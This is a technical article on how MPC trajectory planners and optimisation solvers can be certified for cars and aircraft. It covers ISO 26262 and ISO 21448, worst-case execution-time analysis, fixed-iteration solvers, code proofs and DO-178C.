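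The formula also fits software badly. As Analog Devices points out, a program fails when it meets particular inputs, not after a certain amount of time. If a solver fails only when a gust of wind hits the car on an icy, banked curve, a million cars in a mild climate could drive for decades without triggering the failure. Failure reports are also incomplete, because people are used to glitches that disappear on their own and because backup systems can hide a failure. Some engineers hold that they should fix the cause of any design fault and restart the count.

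### Correct programs with inadequate models

ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, or departures from the intended behaviour. Suppose the lane-keeping controller assumes a dry road, on which the tyres can provide nearly 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The car enters a 250-metre-radius curve at 90 km/h (25 m/s), which requires 25²/250 = 2.5 m/s². On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the tyres can provide only about 1.5 m/s², so the car slides off the road.

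Nothing malfunctioned. As with the tank's half-strength pump, every command was optimal for a wrong model, so tests against the specification would not reveal the danger.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what a component can do. They also look for triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In the example, the fixed assumption about grip is the insufficiency and the ice is the triggering condition. Engineers then improve the design or restrict where the function may operate, test the result and repeat the analysis. They try to reduce the number of dangerous situations, including those nobody has thought of yet.

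### An MPC planner under ISO 21448

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies this procedure to an MPC trajectory planner, which sets the path and speed for the car's other controllers to follow. The planner is a generic design for German motorways at up to 130 km/h. Every 50 milliseconds, it has 30 milliseconds to plan the next 6 seconds in 120 steps. Each plan must end in a safe state, such as a standstill, or in full braking towards one. In an emergency, the planner may relax the constraints for traffic rules and comfort, but it must always respect those that prevent collisions.

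Conrad and Schildbach treated the planner as a part that a supplier develops without knowing the whole car. The supplier writes down its assumptions, and the carmaker has to confirm them later. They assumed a fully accurate map, a complete list of nearby objects and reliable predictions of their movements over the next 6 seconds. These assumptions leave out much of what makes automated driving difficult, including the errors of neural networks that recognise objects in camera images.

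To find weaknesses, they went through the operating conditions, the connections to other modules, the solver's possible outputs, extreme parameter values, known problems of lane-keeping systems, and even the catalogue of German road signs. They identified 14 functional insufficiencies and about 40 triggering conditions. Some examples show how varied these are:

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Proposed remedy |
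|---|---|---|
| Standing traffic just beyond the 6-second horizon | The car cannot stop in time | Lower the maximum speed |
| A gust of wind, or lane markings that suddenly disappear | The planner and the controller below it may work against each other and make the car oscillate | Keep the first 200 milliseconds of the previous plan |
| A faster car cuts in closely | The safety distance is already too short, so no permitted plan exists | Relax the distance to cars that are pulling away |
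| A traffic jam in which drivers must clear a path for ambulances | The planner cannot form such a path | Add a special driving mode |
| A wild boar on the road | The solver may run out of time or find no permitted plan | Use the system only on motorways with game fences |

The speed limit in the first row is the highest speed from which a car braking at a constant rate can stop within the 6-second horizon. It equals the braking rate multiplied by 6 seconds. On a good dry road, where the car brakes at 10 m/s², the limit is 216 km/h, well above the planner's maximum. With a friction coefficient of 0.15, which the original specification allowed, the car brakes at about 1.5 m/s² and the limit is only 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach therefore also proposed a higher minimum friction and a minimum air temperature of 4 °C.

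Keeping the first 200 milliseconds of the old plan means that at 130 km/h the car travels about 7 metres before a new plan takes effect. A human driver typically takes longer to react, between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. Because the car still has a valid plan to follow, the solver can occasionally take up to 180 milliseconds instead of 30.

The planner also needs a rule for each result that the solver can return. If the solver finds an optimal plan, the car uses it, and the car can occasionally use a permitted plan that may not be optimal. If the solver proves that no permitted plan exists, or fails to find one, a backup MPC may take over. The backup runs all the time on a separate computer with a different solver. It ignores comfort and traffic rules and uses a more realistic tyre model, so it can plan manoeuvres close to the limits of grip. If both solvers prove that no permitted plan exists,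 the car switches to an emergency planner that does not use this MPC system. If neither solver finds a plan but at least one has not proved that none exists, the car briefly follows the stored plan while they try again.

Much of this redesign passes the difficulty on to other parts of the car. The backup helps on a slippery road only if something has detected that the road is slippery. The carmaker has to supply a cautious friction estimate for the next 6 seconds, the emergency planner, and the software that recognises wrong-way drivers. Conrad and Schildbach list safe switching between the two MPC planners as an open research problem, along with whether a planner that keeps part of its old plan can always find a new one.

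The study was also done largely on paper. Conrad and Schildbach describe a simulation campaign that would confirm or dismiss many of the suspected conditions, but they leave it for future work. Because there are too many combinations of extreme values to simulate, they propose testing the extremes in pairs. Twelve parameters, each with a low and a high extreme, give 4,096 combinations but only 264 pairs. Testing in pairs would miss a danger that needs three extremes at once, such as the gust on an icy, banked curve.

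Researchers disagree on which constraints the planner may relax. The AutoMPC code treats obstacles and lane boundaries as soft constraints, so it always returns a command, but that command may lead into an obstacle if the penalties are badly chosen. Prignoli, Quan and colleagues (2025) rank the constraints in *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications*, relaxing comfort first and keeping collision avoidance and lane-keeping intact. In their simulations of following and lane-changing, the ranking held under unexpected disturbances. Their optimisation was too slow for real time, so they trained a learning-based algorithm to approximate it. An assessor would need evidence that the approximation also respects the ranking.

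### Production engines and automated driving

Conrad and Schildbach write that MPC had so far not been "considered a viable option for series production". This is wrong if it refers to cars in general, because GM had scheduled an engine controller with an online solver for production from 2018. It is much more plausible if it refers to automated driving systems, whose prototypes are discussed in the preceding sentence. A year later, Schildbach and Pflughaupt still described MPC as a standard research tool for automated vehicles that faced obstacles to use in production cars, mainly its computing needs and the difficulty of implementing it.

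A trajectory planner in a car without an attentive driver also has no fallback as simple as an engine controller's. An engine controller can cause a serious accident, for example by accelerating the car when the driver has not asked it to. But engine software commonly includes a separate monitor that compares the estimated torque with the driver's request and cuts the power if the engine delivers too much. Reduced power is usually safe enough, because the driver can still steer and brake.

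Some companies sell MPC for automated driving. Conrad and Schildbach name ProDriver, from the Swiss company Embotech, which plans a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds in an architecture similar to theirs. Schildbach and Pflughaupt describe it as a package for planning and controlling the motion of single vehicles and fleets. Its sale shows that there is demand, but not that an independent assessor has judged it safe for public roads. BMW has used Embotech's software to move newly built driverless cars around factory grounds. This is much easier than driving on public roads because the cars move slowly, the company controls who enters the area, and a car that detects a fault can stop.

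### The third edition

The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, is still in force. ISO reviewed Part 6, which covers software, in 2024 and confirmed it without changes (ISO 2018). Work on its successor began on 21 October 2024, according to *ISO/WD 26262-6*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027 at the earliest and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needed to cover.

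On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which contains the rules on tools, outside software and proven-in-use arguments. A ballot on Part 10, the guidelines, opened the same day. The draft Part 8 still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope, so ISO 21448 would still cover the case of a correct solver with an inadequate tyre model. ISO covers learned components in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

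## Proving that the solver answers correctly and in time, 2010 to 2026

A lane-keeping controller has to compute each steering correction within a fixed time and check that it is correct. If the controller uses MPC, its developers need evidence that the solver can do this in every state the car might reach, including states they never tested. Researchers have produced a good deal of such evidence since about 2010, mostly for linear models and small problems.

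### How a solver can fail

| Failure | What goes wrong | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many iterations | The deadline passes before the solver has a good command | A proven limit on the solver's work, converted into time on the actual chip |
| No feasible solution | A disturbance leaves no plan that respects every limit | Soft constraints, or proof that the solver reports the problem in time |
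| Rounding error | The chip stores numbers with limited precision, and the errors add up | An error analysis for that number format, and tests on numerically difficult problems |
| Local optimum | The solver stops at a plan that is better than its neighbours but still poor | Proof that the problem is convex |
| Coding fault | The program does not do what its algorithm prescribes | Proofs about the code, coding rules, tests, and a separate check of each answer |

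Infeasibility is the easiest of these to prevent. Johansen noted that if the only hard constraints are limits on the commands, the solver has a permitted plan even before its first iteration. A local optimum is the hardest to rule out when the model is nonlinear, and Johansen saw little hope of a solution outside certain classes of problems. Engineers can restart the solver from several first guesses and keep the best plan, but this does not prove that no better plan exists.

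Johansen also warns of "software aging". A controller that runs for months without a restart may slowly run out of memory because its program fails to release it, overwrite its own data or accumulate rounding errors. A short test would not reveal these problems. He suggests periodic resets as one remedy.

### Why timed tests and iteration caps are not enough

Wu and Braatz (2023) write in *A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC* that most developers estimate the solver's worst-case time by running thousands of closed-loop experiments and analysing the recorded times. This gives no guarantee, because the number of iterations depends on the state, the targets and sometimes the model, all of which change during operation. A controller that balances a pendulum on a cart may depend on eight such numbers. Trying ten values of each would take 100 million test problems, and the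 slowest case could still lie between the tested values.

The risk of missing a deadline is greatest on cheap hardware. In the doctoral thesis *Complexity certification and efficient implementation of model predictive control for embedded applications*, Cimini points out that the average solution time on a low-cost chip is often of the same order of magnitude as the deadline. The solver can therefore miss the deadline if an untested state takes only a few times longer than average to solve.

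Almost every solver lets users cap the number of iterations. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) calls relying on this cap "cheating", because the answers will not all be equally accurate. For example, with a cap of two iterations, the tank controller's simple solver from the first section is exactly right at x = 3, but wrong by 0.125 at x = 1 and by 0.25 at x = 2. A sudden disturbance or a sharp turn often requires more iterations than normal running, so the cap tends to reduce accuracy when the controller needs it most.

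Cimini adds that, for some solvers, capping the number of iterations does not determine the solving time, because some iterations take longer than others. Theorists have shown that a controller can stay stable with only a few iterations per step, but Johansen considers these results mainly conceptual, since engineers often cannot verify the assumptions for a real product.

### What each family of solvers lets engineers bound

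**Active-set methods** guess which limits the best plan will meet exactly. They solve the linear equations that follow from this guess, then add limits to this list, called the working set, or drop them until they find the best plan. These methods reach a very accurate answer in a finite number of steps, and they can start from the previous solution, which often saves most of the computation. In 1972, Klee and Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method, a close relative, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Active-set methods can be just as slow in theory, although they rarely are in practice, so a general bound on their steps is too large to help engineers choose a chip.

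**Interior-point methods** keep the plan strictly inside its limits with a penalty that rises steeply near them, and gradually weaken this penalty. Karmarkar proved in 1984 that the work such a method needs grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Ferreau and colleagues note that the computing load stays fairly constant from one problem to the next. But the version in most software, which usually needs fewer than 50 iterations, has no general proof of convergence and can fail on some problems. The versions with the best proven bounds needed a special starting point, which had to be found by solving another optimisation problem.

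**First-order methods** adjust the plan on each pass to lower its cost, then bring it back within its limits, as the tank's solver does. They need only a few tens of lines of code and suit chips with limited precision. Researchers have proved iteration bounds for them since about 2011, but the bounds depend on the numbers in the problem. Suppose the cost is u² + 100v². A step small enough to be safe for v reduces the error in u by only 1% per pass, so cutting that error a thousandfold takes about 690 passes. If both terms had the same weight, one pass would be enough. Engineers can often reduce the number of passes by rescaling the variables, and faster variants exist. Even so, according to Ferreau and colleagues, first-order methods can be anywhere from orders of magnitude faster to orders of magnitude slower than the two older families.

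### Counting the work on every path

In 2017, Cimini and Bemporad published an analysis of active-set methods that avoids the exponential bound. It calculates exactly how the method behaves on every problem that a particular controller can encounter, rather than how badly it could behave on any possible problem.

In the tank example, the solver begins with an empty working set. It computes −x/2 and checks the result against the pump's limits. If x lies between −2 and 2, the result is within the limits and the solver stops after one iteration. Otherwise it adds the violated limit to the working set, solves again and stops after two iterations. The levels from −10 to 10 therefore fall into three regions, and the worst case is two iterations.

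For larger problems, a desktop program does this step by step. It starts with the whole range of states and divides it into parts according to which limit the solver would add or drop first. The boundaries between the parts are flat because the solver's intermediate answers depend linearly on the state. The program then divides each part in the same way until the solver has finished everywhere, counting the iterations and arithmetic operations along each path. The resulting regions resemble those of explicit MPC, but engineers need them only for the analysis and do not have to store them in the product.

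Cimini applied the method to four demonstration problems from a MATLAB toolbox and compared the solver with a table of explicit control laws.

| Problem | Unknowns | Constraints | Worst-case iterations | Worst-case operations, solver | Worst-case operations, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 10 | 9 | 2,082 | 1,689 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 5 | 10 | 11 | 3,809 | 3,382 |
| Nonlinear plant with a linear controller | 6 | 18 | 13 | 7,747 | 9,184 |
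| AFTI-16 aircraft | 5 | 12 | 16 | 7,807 | 16,434 |

The solver also needs between 9 and 37 square roots, which Cimini counted separately because the time they take varies between chips. The aircraft problem is a standard simulation exercise based on an experimental F-16 fighter. It has 12 constraints and 5 unknowns, so the formula from the section on car engines gives up to 1,586 combinations of constraints that can be exactly at their limits, but the solver never needs more than 16 iterations. Its worst case takes less than half as many operations as searching the table, and it needs about 12.5 kilobytes of memory, compared with 215 for the table. Car engineers preferred tables partly because their worst case was easy to count, but once engineers can count the solver's worst case too, they may find that the solver is also faster.

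Engineers can also use the analysis to make the solver faster. Cimini proposed storing explicit control laws only for the regions where the solver takes longest, which lowers the worst-case solving time by a known amount. He tested an online solver that controlled an electric motor from a cheap signal processor, whose memory was too small for the full table of laws.

Arnström and Axehill extended the method to a wider group of active-set methods in *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (2020). These analyses assumed exact arithmetic. On a real chip, a rounding error near the boundary between two regions could make the solver follow the neighbouring path, or one that the analysis never found. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022) extended the analysis to include such errors.

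Each of these results applies to one model and one set of weights. State measurements and targets can vary within the chosen range, but a calibration engineer who changes a weight has to repeat the analysis. The method does not work for a controller that updates its model while it runs.

### From operations to time on a chip

The number of operations alone does not determine how long a program takes, because compiler settings change the number of instructions, and on many chips the duration of an instruction depends on what ran just before it. Engineers usually estimate the worst-case execution time (WCET) in one of two ways. One is static analysis, which calculates a bound from the program and a model of the chip without running the program. This bound is safe if the chip model is right, but it is often much too high. The other is to measure execution times on the chip, which gives real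 times but only for the inputs tested.

Arnström, Broman and Axehill combine the region analysis with measurement in *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023). For every state in a region, the solver executes the same instructions in the same order, so it takes the same time. Engineers can therefore time one problem from each region on the actual chip, and the longest time is the exact WCET. For the tank, timing the levels 0, 5 and −5 would be enough.

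The proof rests on several assumptions about the chip and the program:

- Each run starts from the same known processor state, or from one that cannot make the solver slower than in the test.
- Nothing interrupts the solver while it runs.
- In each iteration, the working set and the processor's state at the start fully determine which instructions the program executes and which memory addresses it uses.

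To meet the last condition, Arnström and colleagues had to rewrite part of the solver. A normal routine for finding the smallest number in a list does extra work each time it finds a new minimum, so how long it takes depends on the order of the numbers. They replaced it with a routine that does the same arithmetic for every entry.

Arnström and colleagues tested the method on a controller for a pendulum on a cart, with ten unknowns and 20 constraints. The chip was a small microcontroller with an 84 MHz clock and 128 kilobytes of working memory. The analysis took 14 seconds on a desktop computer and produced 89,149 representative problems, which the chip solved in about ten minutes. The slowest took 136,809 clock cycles, or 1.6 milliseconds. They then tried a million random states, and each took exactly the number of cycles predicted for its region.

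A leading commercial static analyser gave a bound of 5.7 million cycles, or 68 milliseconds, for the same program. A developer relying on that bound with a 10-millisecond deadline would have rejected the controller, even though it meets the deadline easily. Ordinary sampling would have done no better, because a grid of 89,149 points covers only about four values of each of the eight parameters.

The number of regions grows much faster than the solution time:

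| Horizon (steps) | Representative problems | Worst-case time | Time for the whole analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,003 | 0.6 ms | 6 seconds |
| 10 | 89,149 | 1.6 ms | 6 minutes |
| 14 | 1,543,888 | 3.8 ms | 2.7 hours |

The analysis times in the table include the time saved by skipping any path that is just the beginning of a longer one. Even so, a controller with many inputs would soon produce more regions than anyone could test.

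The ban on interruptions could be a problem in a car, where the engine control unit runs many tasks and some cannot wait. The result also holds only for one compiled program on one type of chip, so a new compiler version requires new measurements. But a safety requirement with a deadline calls for this kind of evidence, and an assessor could repeat the measurements.

### A solver with a fixed number of iterations

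Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach with EIQP. They designed an interior-point solver that performs the same number of iterations for every problem of a given size, whatever the state, model or weights. The number is

N = ln((n + 1)/ε) / −ln(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)), rounded up

Here n is the number of constraints and ε is the required accuracy. The solver first scales each problem so that two errors start at no more than n + 1. One is the amount by which the current guess violates the equations that define a solution, and the other is its distance from optimality. Each iteration multiplies both errors by exactly 1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1). The formula gives the number of iterations needed to reduce n + 1 to ε.

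The aircraft problem shows how to turn this into seconds. The controller plans ten steps ahead, and each of two commands and two outputs has an upper and a lower limit at every step, so n = 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. Wu and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸. Each iteration then multiplies the errors by 0.954, and the formula gives N = 485. In each iteration the solver has to solve 81 linear equations, which takes about ⅔ × 81³ = 354,000 operations. The total is about 172 million, and on a processor that performs a billion operations per second

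time = 172 million / 1,000 million per second = 0.17 seconds

The controller needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, so this processor would be more than three times too slow. Wu and colleagues measured 8.7 milliseconds, but on an Apple desktop computer with an M4 chip. An embedded product would need a shorter horizon, fewer limits or a faster processor. Engineers can use the formula to find this out before they build anything.

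Most of the computation comes from the limits on outputs. Wu and Braatz had earlier published a similar solver for problems that limit only the commands. For the same aircraft and horizon, it needs 139 iterations and 0.57 million operations, about 300 times fewer, although part of the difference comes from its looser accuracy setting. But safety requirements usually concern outputs, such as a temperature or a distance.

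EIQP also reports when a problem is infeasible, meaning that no plan can respect all the limits. It adds two unknowns, τ and κ. If the problem has a solution, κ shrinks towards zero and τ does not; otherwise the reverse happens. The program compares the two after the last iteration. Wu and colleagues tested this on random problems to which they had added contradictory constraints. EIQP detected every case. MATLAB's standard solver missed many, and OSQP, a popular first-order solver, missed some even when allowed up to 500,000 iterations. A reliable report within the deadline lets the system switch to a backup controller instead of applying a meaningless command.

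Soft constraints avoid the problem, and Wu, Zhou and Braatz (2024), in *A Parallel Vector-form LDL⊤ Decomposition for Accelerating Execution-time-certified ℓ1-penalty Soft-constrained MPC*, showed how to combine them with a guarantee on execution time. Their penalty is proportional to the size of each violation, not its square. Suppose the tank's level is x = 1 and should not exceed 0.3 after the next step, which requires u = −0.7, and the shadow price of this limit is 0.8. With a penalty of ten times the square of the violation, the controller sets u = −0.667 and slightly exceeds the limit, even though it could be met. With a proportional penalty, any weight above 0.8 gives exactly u = −0.7. The controller then breaks a limit only when the limits cannot all be met, provided that engineers set each weight above the limit's shadow price.

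EIQP performs a fixed number of operations, but that does not guarantee a fixed running time. In a simulated cruise control problem on the desktop computer, it took an average of 0.065 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.008. Its times varied far less than those of MATLAB's active-set solver, which averaged 0.297 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.252. A strict time bound would also need control over the processor's starting state, as in the pendulum experiment.

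The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. In the aircraft simulations, the controller stayed within all limits with a horizon of 10 steps but slightly exceeded them with horizons of 15 steps or more. Wu and colleagues explain that longer horizons make the problem numerically difficult, so the solver needs a smaller ε and therefore more time. They also had to abandon a method of solving the linear equations that needed less computation, because it became unreliable in the last iterations.

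Guaranteeing the solution time also makes the solver slower. Ordinary interior-point solvers usually finish in fewer than 50 iterations, compared with 485 here. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) notes that EIQP's time certificate makes it considerably slower in practice. In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) made the earlier solver for command limits five times faster without weakening its bound, but the improvement does not cover limits on outputs.

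Because the number of iterations does not depend on the model, such solvers also suit controllers whose model changes during operation. One common form of nonlinear MPC approximates the nonlinear problem with a new QP at each step. The formula bounds the time needed to solve each QP, but not the error from the approximation.

### Proofs about the code

An iteration bound is a theorem about an algorithm on paper, so it doesn't rule out programming errors, such as mixing up two indices, that could make the product fail.

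From about 2010, the aerospace engineer Eric Feron, the computer scientist Pierre-Loïc Garoche and their colleagues worked to extend such theorems to the code itself, first for the stability of simple linear controllers and later for convex optimisation. Their code generators write logical statements, called annotations, as comments beside the C instructions. For a loop, an annotation gives a property that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. A separate verification program then tries to prove that the instructions satisfy the annotations.

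A 2020 study by Cohen, Feron and Garoche applied this approach to the ellipsoid method, one of the simplest convex solvers to analyse. The method keeps a region that contains the best plan, cuts it through the middle and discards the half that cannot contain the plan. With one unknown, the region is an interval. For the tank at x = 1.2, the search starts with the interval from −1 to 1. At its middle, u = 0, the cost's slope, 2x + 4u, is 2.4. The slope is positive, so the best command must be lower, and the interval shrinks to −1 to 0. After ten such steps, the middle of the interval is within 0.001 of the best command, −0.6. The annotation for this loop would state that the interval always contains the best command.

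Rounding can break this property. The slope is almost zero close to the best command, so a tiny error can give it the wrong sign, and the program then discards the half that contains the answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated how large the errors could become and enlarged the region slightly at each step to compensate. However, the ellipsoid method is much slower in practice than interior-point methods. Members of the same group also generated and verified code for an interior-point method.

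Specialists need a lot of time to write the annotations and supporting proofs. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which should reduce that time. An assessor would not have to trust the AI, because the proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. People would still have to check that the annotations express the right requirements.

Engineers can also leave the solver unproven and check each of its answers. For a convex QP, a short program can do this with a few multiplications if the solver supplies its shadow prices along with the command. Suppose the tank's solver returns −0.375 at x = 1. The cost's slope there is 0.5 and the command is not at a limit, so a better command exists and the program rejects the answer. At x = 3 and u = −1 the slope is 2, but only a command below −1 would reduce the cost, which is outside the pump's limit, so the program accepts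 the answer. Such a checker is far easier to verify than the solver, but the system still needs a backup for when the checker rejects an answer.

### Coding rules and tests

Embedded programs normally reserve all their memory at startup, so they cannot run out of it after months of operation. The MISRA C coding rules discourage or forbid requesting memory during operation, functions that call themselves, and many other C features that often lead to mistakes. Software tools can check code for violations of most of these rules. A program can follow all of them and still compute the wrong command, for example because the model has a wrong sign.

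Wu and colleagues describe EIQP as a single C file that is easy to build into a product, but it calls two standard libraries for its linear algebra. A carmaker would also have to assess those libraries or replace them. The AutoMPC code by Schildbach and Pflughaupt has no such dependencies. It also checks and corrects its inputs and tries to recover from internal errors.

Many small chips can handle only single-precision numbers quickly, and some low-end industrial controllers have no floating-point hardware. Near 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The EIQP aircraft tests used a finer accuracy of 10⁻⁸, so the solver would probably need double precision, which small microcontrollers have to emulate slowly in software. Cimini reports that active-set methods can reach high accuracy in single precision even on difficult problems, but Ferreau and colleagues say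 that both active-set and interior-point methods are hard to run on devices with limited precision.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the finished control computer runs as it would in the product, but is connected to a simulator instead of the machine. This can reveal faults in the timing, the wiring of signals and the compiled code that a desktop simulation would miss. The test is slow because the simulator has to run in real time. At one command every 50 milliseconds, a million commands take 14 hours. Johansen therefore recommends faster software simulations for broad searches and specially designed scenarios for rare faults.

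In fault injection, a test engineer deliberately causes a fault, for example by freezing a sensor value, changing a number in memory or forcing the solver to stop early, and then checks that the system detects it. These tests show how the product reacts to the faults that someone thought of.

Somebody also has to maintain the solver. Ferreau and colleagues note that scientists may finish their doctoral theses and leave, while a product may need support for decades. They see this as a reason to choose an algorithm that ordinary engineers can understand and that clearly indicates why it failed. A company might reasonably prefer a slower solver just because it is easier to maintain.

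### What a proof of the solver leaves open

Johansen argues that even "perfect software" would not make a controller safe, because the models, equipment and materials are uncertain. A time bound and a code proof would both have remained valid for the tank with the half-strength pump.

The published simulations rarely test how a controller performs when the real system differs from its model. In both aircraft studies by Wu and his co-authors, the controller used a linear model of the aircraft in one flight condition, and neither study reports results for an aircraft that differs from that model. Good results in such simulations support the claim that the solver is fast enough, but they give little evidence about whether the controller could fly a real aircraft at another speed.

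The constraints come from people as well. If nobody wrote down that the tank overflows at 8 centimetres above its target level, the solver can return an optimal plan that makes it overflow. A proof can show that the program respects every limit in the problem, but not that no limit is missing. Engineers also choose the range of states that a region analysis covers. If they certified the tank's solver for levels within 10 centimetres of the target, the guarantee does not apply when the level is 12 centimetres below it.

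Even a flawless solver can control a plant badly for a long time if a sensor fails. Suppose the level sensor sticks at zero while a leak adds 0.2 centimetres per step. At every step the solver receives x = 0 and correctly returns u = 0, well before the deadline. After 50 steps the level is 10 centimetres too high. The solver's output would not reveal the fault, so a separate program would have to detect that the level reading never changes.

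## Aircraft and rockets, 1990s to 2026

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority such as the FAA or EASA has approved the design, including its software. A company that wanted to use MPC to control an airliner would therefore have to convince that authority that its solver is reliable. Rocket companies face a different kind of approval, and SpaceX has used onboard solvers to land boosters since the mid-2010s.

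### DO-178C and DO-333

Most applicants show that their software is acceptable by following DO-178C, which dates from 2011. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed, and the worst effect determines the software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
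| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. For software, DO-178C sets objectives for the development process rather than requiring developers to calculate such a rate. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them.

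Developers break each aircraft requirement down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones that a programmer can code from. They record the links in both directions, so an assessor can trace a requirement to its code and also find code that no requirement calls for. Test engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. A gap in this structural coverage points to a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code. Developers must also establish the software's worst-case execution time and memory use on the aircraft's own computer.

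A supplement, DO-333, allows mathematical proofs to replace some reviews and tests. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never confirms a property that could be false. Developers must justify every assumption and still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380.

### Where a solver strains the objectives

A company that wants to control an airliner's elevators with an iterative solver at level A would first have difficulty writing a testable requirement. For a PID controller, a test engineer can calculate the exact output from the formula. For the solver, the requirement might be that each command is within 0.1 degrees of the best one for every permitted state. The engineer then needs an independent way to find or check the best command, such as a second solver or the short optimality check from the previous section.

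Tracing the requirements is harder too. An airliner must not exceed a certain load factor, often 2.5 times the force of gravity, but no line of the solver deals with that limit, since the same code could control a refinery. The limit is in the data the solver reads, along with the model and the weights. DO-178C has rules for verifying such data, and an assessor could trace the requirement to the number 2.5 and to the part of the model that predicts the load. Weights are harder to trace because each one affects everything the controller does and usually has no requirement of its own. The company would have to justify each weight with stability analysis and simulations of the whole aircraft.

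At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the tank's solver from the first section stops when its last step was smaller than 0.001 or when it has made 12 passes. This calls for three tests:

- Neither condition holds, and the solver continues.
- Only the small step stops it.
- Only the limit of 12 passes stops it.

The third test is impossible because the step always falls below 0.001 within ten passes. The developers would have to justify the limit as a precaution, trigger it artificially or remove it. They could avoid the problem with a solver that always makes ten passes.

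Full code coverage is also weaker evidence for a solver than for ordinary control software. Testing the tank at levels of 1, 3 and −3 centimetres would run every line that computes and clips its command. A large solver runs the same few loops for almost every problem, so a handful of tests can cover the code and still miss the state in which it converges slowly. The region analysis from the previous section would provide one test for each path the solver can take.

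That analysis, or a fixed number of iterations, could also support the timing objective. To cover the arithmetic, developers would need to analyze rounding errors. Under DO-333, they could use proofs about the solver's code, such as the 2020 proof for the ellipsoid method, but they would also have to show that the proof holds for the compiled program.

### A Boeing 747 on a chip

In October 1992, an El Al Boeing 747 freighter lost both engines on its right wing and crashed into an apartment building in Amsterdam. Maciejowski and Jones argued from simulations in 2003 that MPC might have prevented the crash, given accurate information about the damage. After a failure, software can change the model and the limits, and the optimiser then redistributes the work among the remaining control surfaces. If an elevator jams at 5 degrees, for example, its lower and upper limits both become 5 degrees.

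Hartley, Jerez and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive control using an FPGA with application to aircraft control*, built a single-chip controller for a simulated 747. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Every 0.2 seconds the controller set 17 commands for the ailerons, spoilers, elevators, stabiliser, rudders and engines. It planned 12 steps ahead by solving a quadratic program (QP) with 377 unknowns and 408 limits. The limits applied only to commands, so a permitted plan always existed.

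The solver always ran 18 iterations and took 12 milliseconds, within the 200-millisecond deadline. In a six-minute simulated flight, the aircraft turned by 90 degrees, descended 200 metres and slowed by 10 metres per second. The chip's commands stayed within their limits and differed from those of a more precise solver by at most 0.1% of each command's range.

These results depended on scaling the numbers. In separate software tests without scaling, the controller failed to stabilise the aircraft, even when each of the 18 iterations ran 1,032 passes of an inner routine for solving linear equations. With two kinds of scaling, 41 passes were enough to keep the worst-case accuracy.

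An FPGA can provide timing guarantees accurate to a single clock cycle. Hartley and colleagues give a formula for the computation time, which yields about 2.5 million cycles for this controller, but they report a solution time of 2.9 million. An assessor would want an explanation for the difference.

The choice of 18 iterations came from testing. The formula for EIQP, the solver with a proven iteration count, gives 1,181 iterations for a problem with 408 limits and an accuracy of 10⁻⁸. If each took as long as an iteration on this chip, the calculation would last almost 0.8 seconds, about four times the deadline. A solver specialised for limits on commands would be faster, but at this size a proven iteration count can require much more computing time than one chosen by testing.

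The prediction model was also valid only near an altitude of 600 metres and a speed of 133 metres per second, and it ignored the flaps and landing gear. A certified version would need models for the rest of the flight, and its chip design would come mainly under DO-254, the separate guidance for airborne electronic hardware.

### The Delft work with Airbus

Ferranti (2017), in *Online optimization-based predictive flight control using first-order methods*, studied MPC for the longitudinal control (pitch, speed and altitude) of an Airbus passenger aircraft. Airbus engineers took part in the project. In simulation, MPC followed its targets better than a PID controller when a manoeuvre pushed the controls to their limits.

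The work also dealt with elevators that stop moving. An elevator may have jammed permanently, or the air may be pushing on it harder than its actuator can push back, a problem that disappears when the air loads fall. Ferranti designed a controller that diagnoses the cause by changing the elevator's limits in the optimisation problem, and then adapts to the fault.

Ferranti writes that, from an industrial perspective, an iterative optimiser affects the reliability of the design. To address this, the optimiser should have a certifiable worst-case running time and use simple arithmetic. Moderately accurate answers are enough in practice. The thesis therefore uses first-order methods, which can avoid inverting matrices.

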